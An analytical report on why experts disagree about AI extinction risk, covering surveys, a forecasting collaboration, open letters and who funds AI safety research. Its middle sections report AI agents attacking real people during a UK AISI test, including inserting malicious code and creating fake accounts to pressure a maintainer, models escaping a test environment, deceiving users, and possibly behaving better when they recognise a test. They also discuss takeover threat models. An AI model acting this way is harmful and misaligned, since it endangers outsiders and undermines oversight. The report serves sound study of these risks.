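| AI Impacts survey | "Extremely bad" outcome | None | AI outperforms humans at every task | Median of 5% |
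| 2022 tournament | Human extinction | 2100 | None | Median of 3% for AI experts, 0.4% for superforecasters |

The first two studies in the table use death-toll thresholds that differ by a factor of about 800. One also reports the mean answer and the other the median, which can differ as much as they did for the toxicologists. Saeri and colleagues warn against comparing their results with forecasting tournaments, whose estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

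Wording matters even within a single survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and the median was 10 per cent, even though the second question covered only one of the ways it could happen. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the report and post that launched its expert panel, because their wording presented panellists' predictions of one another's opinions as probabilities of the events themselves.

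All these studies are hard to generalise from because of how their participants were selected. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not reply, so the share of all those emailed who think researchers should be concerned could in principle be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but people who find the subject silly may well have deleted the email. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 20 per cent led to a completed survey. Their other participants nominated themselves or came through professional networks.

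The definition of an expert also affects the result. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years' work in a relevant role or three research contributions on AI governance and risk, and people who doubt the danger seldom spend years working on it. Surveys of conference authors have the opposite problem, because people who believed AI would kill everyone might not have gone into AI research. Field's safety researchers averaged 1.6 out of 5 for agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. There were only about ten safety researchers, but a gap this large means that organisers can change a survey's headline result considerably by changing whom they invite.

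Superforecasters have shown their skill mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. The tournament's experts were more likely to have social ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Of the experts, 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

### What happened when the two sides talked?

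If experts disagreed mainly because they had not heard one another's arguments, a long discussion should have brought them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a discussion, held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and two were domain experts.

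For eight weeks the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million. The median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent among concerned participants and rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among sceptics, leaving the concerned group's estimate more than 160 times higher. Discussion may not explain even this small movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because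 policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects, a common subject of public debate, were not strong cruxes.

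The groups were closer on some other questions. Both thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

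Some of the disagreement may also come from the definition of catastrophe. Permanent AI rule over eight billion people in a prosperous economy would not meet it, though most people would call that a loss of control. Someone could therefore expect an AI takeover and still report a low probability of catastrophe.

One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. This is true of measures with few drawbacks. A measure worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.01 per cent is justified on either group's estimate. If the threshold is 5 per cent, as it might be for a long halt to AI development, only the concerned group's estimate justifies it. The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the project does not show how divided the whole field is. Its results do suggest that governments should not expect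 a few more conferences to end the division.

### Why do experts disagree?

Experts disagree about the risk partly because they expect AGI at different times. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the expert expected it around 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it coming before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance after 2065. Someone who expects AGI in 2065 can reasonably hope that researchers will have learned to control it by then.

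But timing cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both sides of the adversarial collaboration expected powerful AI this century. They disagreed more about what would follow, particularly how soon AI would become far more capable than humans and how often it would develop goals that could lead to human extinction.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the concerned side's reasons for expecting AI to have dangerous goals. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. An automated training process shapes an AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Nobody can read from the weights how the system will act in unfamiliar situations, or edit them to give it a chosen goal.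 Developers have not managed to stop current systems from cheating on tasks and lying to users, which should be easier than controlling a system cleverer than themselves. If AI takes over AI research, it may advance from human to far superhuman ability within months or a few years, and people might then be unable to correct their first serious mistake.

The argument gives stronger grounds for saying that developers cannot rule out a catastrophe than for predicting one, because a system with unpredictable flaws would not necessarily want to disempower people. Supporters usually fill this gap with "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Critics reply that this assumes a system that pursues goals single-mindedly, which developers may never build. In Field's survey, respondents who thought future AI would be a tool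 without goals also tended to think they could switch it off.

Scher and colleagues also claim a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. The surveys support this claim only if a chance of a few per cent counts as significant. They do not show broad support for the group's proposed international ban on training more powerful systems.

Experts also disagree about whether institutions will adapt in time. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make the more optimistic case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously that it might automate AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they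 expect its effects to arrive at the pace that people and organisations change. They would therefore put more effort into reforming institutions and making society resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

This is a good reply to forecasts in which a new model transforms the economy within a year, because a hospital cannot reorganise itself as fast as a laboratory can release software. It is a weaker reply to dangers that do not depend on adoption, since an AI agent could break into a hospital's computers whether or not the hospital had adopted it. Scher and colleagues would add that competition prevents developers from slowing down on their own, even when their leaders fear the outcome.

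The expert panel was similarly divided. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

Finally, experts differ over what counts as evidence. The sceptics in the collaboration generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents. Both observations are true, but they are not enough to determine which kind of case AI is.

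Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. Sixty-three per cent of his respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was only –0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also had participants read a short passage, in some cases a warning about AI, and found no clear change in their views, which fits the collaboration better than his explanation.

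### Whose forecasts of AI progress held up?

Researchers can check forecasts of AI's capabilities long before they can check forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of capability forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

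For example, superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he too underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. He had predicted a score of 32 per cent by the end of the year, and models had reached 94 per cent by September.

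Forecasters have changed their minds slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Todd's results weaken the argument that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts on catastrophe because they have a better record. The two groups' records were more even on questions closer to this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions about AI and other global risks that had been resolved by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall.

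Faster progress should still raise most people's estimates of the risk. Suppose a forecaster accepts the panel's median figures for 2100, 2 per cent after slow progress and 10 per cent after rapid progress, and ignores anything in between. If she thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance, her overall estimate is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%.

If Todd's evidence persuades her that the chance is 60 per cent, her estimate rises to 6.8 per cent. But however fast AI improves, her estimate cannot rise above 10 per cent unless she also changes her mind about what powerful AI would do. Correct predictions of test scores are not evidence about that, because a sceptic who expected AI to solve hard mathematics by 2026 and remain under human control has also been right so far.

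### How does the mechanism compare with ozone?

Scientists in 1987 were less sure of the extent of ozone loss than of Dimitrov's other two kinds of knowledge. But their forecasts of that loss had varied only about eightfold, which seems small compared with the gap between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. They could also test each chemical reaction in a laboratory.

The consequences of an AI catastrophe are easy to describe and would certainly cross borders. However, Dimitrov's theory concerns governments that have good reason to expect harm from what other countries are doing. With AI, that expectation is in dispute because experts disagree about how the harm would come about. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually do not specify the physical steps. Chin had to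 illustrate such a takeover with a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and drones. In Chin's gradual version, AI displaces people from paid work until they can no longer support themselves and lose their autonomy.

People who fear an AI takeover can reply that we may expect to lose to a much stronger chess player without knowing which moves will beat us. This is a fair reply about the last step, but it assumes we have an opponent. Evidence could help with the earlier steps, some of which researchers have observed.

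| Step towards loss of control | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers build AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision | Observed |
| Some agents cheat or deceive people to complete a task | Observed, in tests and in ordinary use |
| An agent acts against outsiders when nobody has asked it to | Observed during a test in July 2026 |
| Agents keep aims of their own across many situations and resist correction | Mostly inferred |
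| Such agents gain enough power that people cannot stop them | Inferred |

The July case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

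In October AISI published an analysis of why the model had done this. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, which suggests that it had not attacked simply because it took the exercise for a simulation. When asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the model could usually recognise the harm, but this did not reliably stop it from attacking.

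The July attack is direct evidence for the third step in the table and much weaker evidence for the fourth. The model attacked outsiders while carrying out a hacking task that people had given it, with safeguards off, and its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it had a lasting aim of its own. Other tests have been more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case. A sceptic can therefore regard the July attack as a serious product defect, while someone more worried can regard it as an early sign of what more capable systems will do.

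### What would settle it?

Scientists faced a similar choice over the ozone hole, which could have come from chlorine or from a change in the winds. In 1987, researchers flew into the hole and found that ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose, as the chlorine theory predicted. A change in the winds would not have explained this pattern.

For AI, the comparable finding would distinguish an agent that breaks rules to finish its task from one that protects an aim of its own. Researchers might find, for instance, that an agent gives up its assigned task to preserve another aim and hides that aim when developers try to train it away. The finding would be much stronger if several laboratories reproduced it without planting the aim, and if the behaviour became more common in more capable models, as the concerned side predicts. If far more capable models showed no such behaviour for years, the concerned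 side should lower its estimates of the risk. METR's tests for self-copying and evading shutdown would supply only part of this evidence, because they measure what a system can do rather than what it tends to do.

Such a finding would be harder to obtain than the one about ozone because an AI model, unlike chlorine sampled by an aircraft, may behave differently when it recognises a test. When AISI replayed the July scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often, and their outputs more often stated that they were being tested. Either better behaviour or better detection of tests could explain the drop in attacks.

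A disaster could also change experts' minds, but perhaps not about loss of control. The expert panel thought AI would probably cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, most commonly through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. An AI error that cut off a city's electricity in winter might well persuade a government to regulate, but it would provide very little evidence about whether a more capable AI would try to take control.

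## What do open letters on AI extinction risk show?

An open letter shows that its signers were willing to put their names to its wording, but not how many of their colleagues agree, because nobody counts the people who read it and declined to sign. Since 2023, AI researchers and company leaders have signed several letters, some warning of a danger and others demanding a policy.

| Date | Organiser | Signers (early count) | Danger stated | Policy demanded |
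|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Over 1,100 | Several, including loss of control over civilisation | A pause of at least six months in training AI more powerful than GPT-4 |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | About 350 | Extinction | None |
| March 2024 | International Dialogues on AI Safety | 24 | Catastrophe from unprecedented technology | Five "red lines" for AI systems |
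| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over 50,000 | In a preamble, harms up to extinction | A ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | 1,134 | AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control it | Tools for slowing AI development |

### Stating a danger or demanding a policy

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence, calls for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DailyAI (2023), the signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to create "common knowledge", so that each worried expert would know that many others were worried too. A letter suits this purpose because it needs many respected signers but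 not a majority of experts.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, had published its pause letter two months earlier. Fortune (2023) reported that the signers, including Elon Musk, also wanted liability rules, public money for safety research and new regulators. The institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

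The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in a statement it published in October 2025. The signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the political strategist Steve Bannon among them, and the Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates. Governments have often treated disagreement among experts as a reason to delay action, but here disagreement would keep the ban in place. This is the strong reading of precaution, with scientific consensus as part of the threshold that developers would have to meet.

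The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together small groups of Chinese and Western experts, who write longer and more specific statements. Bengio and three others started them in October 2023. In Beijing the following March, the participants drew red lines against autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, cyberattacks, deception and help with weapons, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. In Venice that September, they added that developers should have to show their own governments that their systems will not cross these lines (the text is in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*). In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

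The fifth dialogue, in London, produced a testable warning. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signers expect people with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Its signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). A few days before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes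 a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers and found that "they don't want a pause". They want the option to pause, but they did not name the warning sign at which to slow down, which a conditional commitment would do.

### What a thousand signatures can show

Suppose a country has 10,000 toxicologists, and 1,000 of them sign a letter saying the sealant in its water mains is dangerous. The number of signatures depends on how many toxicologists agree and how many of those bother to sign.

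| | If most agree | If few agree |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicologists who agree | 8,000 (80%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Share of them who sign | 12.5% | 50% |
| Signatures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-signers who agree | 7,000 of 9,000 (78%) | 1,000 of 9,000 (11%) |

The health ministry would receive the same letter in both cases. Telephoning 20 non-signers chosen at random would distinguish the cases better than another thousand signatures would, because the ministry would expect about 16 to agree in the first case and about two in the second.

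A letter can prove majority support if more than half of a known group signs. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. A much smaller share of staff signed the employees' statement of 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a count showing that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include accountants and salespeople. The other 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff may agree, disagree or never have considered the question. Surveys can also reach people who would not volunteer a signature. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half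 of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

### Wording and cost

A short text attracts more signers because it leaves out what they disagree about. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed an 88-word statement that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* lists Bengio and Yann LeCun as signers, although LeCun thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected a net loss and three expected net growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). All 16 could probably have signed the statement without changing their answers, since it allowed for both large job losses and major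 gains in living standards.

The sentence on extinction is just as broad, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1 per cent and wants more grants can sign it alongside one who puts it at 50 per cent and wants a ban.

Mowshowitz thought *Pacing the Frontier* had gained support by asking for preparation instead of immediate action, using "pace" instead of "pause", and not spelling out the threat to human existence. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this "softpedaling". He said that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2–20 per cent and others at 90 per cent or more, and that a bridge with such odds would close immediately. His range omits the sceptics, whose median estimate in the adversarial collaboration was 0.12 per cent. But his complaint about the wording is fair, because a minister cannot tell from the letter whether the signers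 fear extinction or a few more cyberattacks on companies. Mowshowitz replied that the word "stop" would have lost many signers.

Even people who sign the same specific demand may want different things. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec contacted the first hundred signers of the pause letter. Many of those they spoke to did not expect a six-month pause to happen or to achieve much, and relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity. A more common worry was that competition between companies such as Google and OpenAI had made development too fast. The number of signatures is therefore higher than the number of signers who believed in extinction risk, or even in the pause.

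A signature is better evidence of conviction when the signer gives up or risks something by signing. Musk had registered a new AI company earlier in the month the pause letter was published, and he kept building it after signing. For an ordinary employee, criticising the industry can be riskier. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers of *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, which made it safer for their staff to sign, and it did not oblige either company to slow down.

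Jacob Coxon sacrificed more for his warning than signing an open letter requires. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that AI developers sincerely think their work could kill everyone this decade (reproduced in Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Giving up such a job is good evidence that he meant it, though he could still be wrong. Other researchers supported him, including Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety and now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The Pentagon rejected the warning (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026).

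### Two earlier campaigns

In November 1992, the Union of Concerned Scientists published the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*, signed by about 1,700 scientists, including most living Nobel laureates in the sciences. They warned that people and the natural world were "on a collision course", and listed dangers from overfishing to ozone loss. In 2017, William Ripple and colleagues published a second warning, which more than 15,000 scientists signed. It reported that humanity had made enough progress on only one of the problems that could be tracked from the first warning, the loss of the ozone layer. Governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, five years before the 1992 warning, so the warning did not cause the treaty.

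The Oregon petition gathered far more signatures for the opposite cause. In 1998 the chemist Arthur Robinson began collecting signatures for a text urging the American government to reject the Kyoto Protocol and denying that there was convincing evidence of catastrophic warming. Frederick Seitz, who had helped to found the George C. Marshall Institute, wrote the covering letter. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. But anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign, which made millions of Americans eligible, and the organisers' list included only 39 climatologists.

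In 2001, *Scientific American* traced 26 signers of the petition who claimed doctorates in climate-related sciences. Eleven still agreed with it, six would no longer sign, three did not remember it, five did not answer and one had died. The AI pause letter at first carried false names, including Xi Jinping's, whereas the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that staff verified signers by email or personal contact. Such checks prevent fraud, but organisers of AI letters would need a follow-up like the magazine's to show what signers believe.

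The petition could still mislead people. In an experiment with 2,167 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2017) told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, which raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. Others saw the petition's claim, which lowered their estimates by about 9 points. Those who saw both barely changed their estimates, so a long list of names had cancelled out the effect of a much better measure of scientific opinion.

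There is less experimental evidence about officials. In a 2023 study, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories engaged the legislators' offices about as well as expert information did. But the researchers measured clicks and webinar attendance, and an official who reads about a danger may still vote against acting on it.

### What followed the letters of 2023?

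| 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 16 May | Altman proposes licences for powerful AI at a US Senate hearing |
| 24 May | The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, discusses AI risks, including "existential threats", with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction |
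| 7 June | Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November | At the summit, held at Bletchley Park, 28 countries including China agree to cooperate on AI risks |

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could explain both the letters and governments' interest in AI risk, so the order of events doesn't show that the letters caused that interest. Whether governments adopted the letters' specific proposals is better evidence of influence. No government imposed the six-month pause, the pause letter's most distinctive demand. The statement on extinction proposed no policy to look for in later laws.

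Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a major speech in September 2023, and Sunak quoted it a week before his summit. It gave them an authoritative way to mention extinction without sounding eccentric. But it did not introduce Sunak to the subject, because he had discussed existential threats before it appeared. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the series of scientific reports that Bengio and colleagues write. The letters may have made that decision easier, but no one has shown that it depended on them.

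### Distraction or advertisement?

Within days of the pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of language models, objected that the letter focused on imaginary future dangers and ignored present harms, such as the exploitation of workers. They also argued that it hyped AI products by making them sound more powerful than they were. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in its press release that governments need to address immediate risks and the risk of extinction together.

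Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of the objection in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but it does not settle whether legislators can attend to both, because parliaments have limited time to pass laws.

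Critics who dismiss the warnings as advertising argue that companies call their products dangerous to make them sound impressive, and may gain from rules that burden smaller rivals. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, urged governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it entrench American laboratories. Coxon insisted that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives soften their language for the press. Advertising may motivate a chief executive, but it poorly explains warnings from Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, or from academics with nothing to sell.

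Companies' endorsements deserve more suspicion than individuals' signatures. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI backed *Pacing the Frontier* and also signed a letter, organised by Microsoft, in favour of models that anyone can download. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes the Microsoft letter as an attempt to discourage the government from restricting such models. The two positions are compatible, but OpenAI could support both without giving anything up. A company could show that it meant the warning by naming in advance a test result that would make it stop training.

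## Are AI safety experts an independent epistemic community?

Researchers who try to prevent AI catastrophes share many values but disagree about policy, so they probably form several epistemic communities in Haas's sense, not one. Much of their funding comes from a few donors with stakes in AI companies. Critics who call these researchers dependent mean at least four different things, and some of these charges are much better supported than others.

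### Haas's four conditions

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It concluded that groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly to what we should do now) had merged into one epistemic community. But it defined such a community by its values and methods of producing knowledge, whereas Haas also required shared causal beliefs and a shared policy.

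The field meets Haas's condition of shared values fairly well, but partly because its members define it narrowly. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) found no consensus on what counts as AI safety research. Many researchers treat bias and privacy breaches as marginal, although AI systems already harm people in these ways. A broader definition would include critics such as Heidy Khlaaf. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she objects that Anthropic has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on current harms.

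Members of the narrower group largely agree that the risk arises because developers cannot yet reliably control what goals a powerful AI system would pursue. They disagree about how likely this is to end in disaster, but Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs does not require them to agree on the probability.

They also have their own ways of judging evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, they escaped academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. A forum post can attract criticism within hours, much faster than a journal article, but most of the critics share the author's outlook. Prize competitions suggest that the field does reward dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, held an essay contest on AI risk and gave both $50,000 first prizes to sceptical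 essays. One argued that interest rates showed financial markets were not expecting transformative AI soon, and the other criticised an analogy with human evolution that many pessimists relied on.

AI safety experts disagree most about policy. Some want an international ban on more powerful systems and others want the option to slow down, while Anthropic builds such systems on the theory that careful developers should be at the frontier. Those who want a ban and those who want careful companies to lead could each form an epistemic community, but they could hardly belong to the same one.

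Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, compared the AI safety field's influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He found that the field had many attributes of an epistemic community but no lasting influence on policy, which he blamed on great-power competition. American officials were receptive under President Biden, until political divisions and pressure to deregulate prevailed. China's government supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

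Kalish's explanation is plausible but hard to test with these two countries, because both were in the same rivalry. Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China a year before he signed his executive order on AI, so rivalry did not stop his officials from listening to the experts. A change of government or the experts' disagreement about policy could also explain why their influence faded.

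### Who pays for the research?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

| Date | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy to OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy to found CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University | $55 million over five years |
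| 2024 | Coefficient's commitments to AI safety | $168 million |
| 2025 | Coefficient's commitments to AI safety | $351 million |
| August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others to Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation | Over $100 million |
| February 2026 | Anthropic to Public First Action, a campaign group that favours AI safeguards | $20 million |

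*A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of the field's history, lists the 2017 and 2019 grants. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

The dataset's compiler argues that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, and lists $159 million for Britain's AISI. That claim is doubtful, because Coefficient reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025, more than the $335 million the dataset itemises from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026. Outsiders cannot calculate Coefficient's exact share because it does not publish every grant, so *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to the field's donors, relies on the public ones.

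Donors and companies also have close personal and financial ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025, according to the critical forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote an influential report on power-seeking AI at Open Philanthropy, also moved to Anthropic. Moskovitz and another large donor, Jaan Tallinn, invested in the company in 2021. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of both men's wealth now depends on AI.

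That dependence may grow. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) notes that Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

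Some of the money pays for advice and publicity. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million the year before for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, who went to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. TechCongress, which also places technologists in Congress, has offered an AI Safety Fellowship, according to forum user dschwarz. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, describes a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement that is paying for news coverage of AI.

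### Four charges of dependence

Bass (2026) made the most pointed version of the accusation in a post on X. He claimed that METR, which tests AI systems, depends on donors whose Anthropic shares had grown in value from $500 million to over $7 billion. He also claimed that the same donors pay for alarming journalism, and that none of these groups can therefore afford to let Anthropic fail. If he is right about the money, officials have a reason to check METR's findings. But to prove the accusation, he would also need to show that METR had altered or softened a finding to please a donor.

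His accusation combines several charges, all of which could apply equally to sceptics of regulation who take money from industry.

| Charge | What would support it | Safety researchers | Industry-funded sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased findings | Funded researchers report different results from others who study the same systems | Nobody has made a systematic comparison | Nobody has made a systematic comparison |
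| Selection | Donors or employers mainly choose people who already agree with them | Strong circumstantial evidence | Some: people who fear AI may avoid building it |
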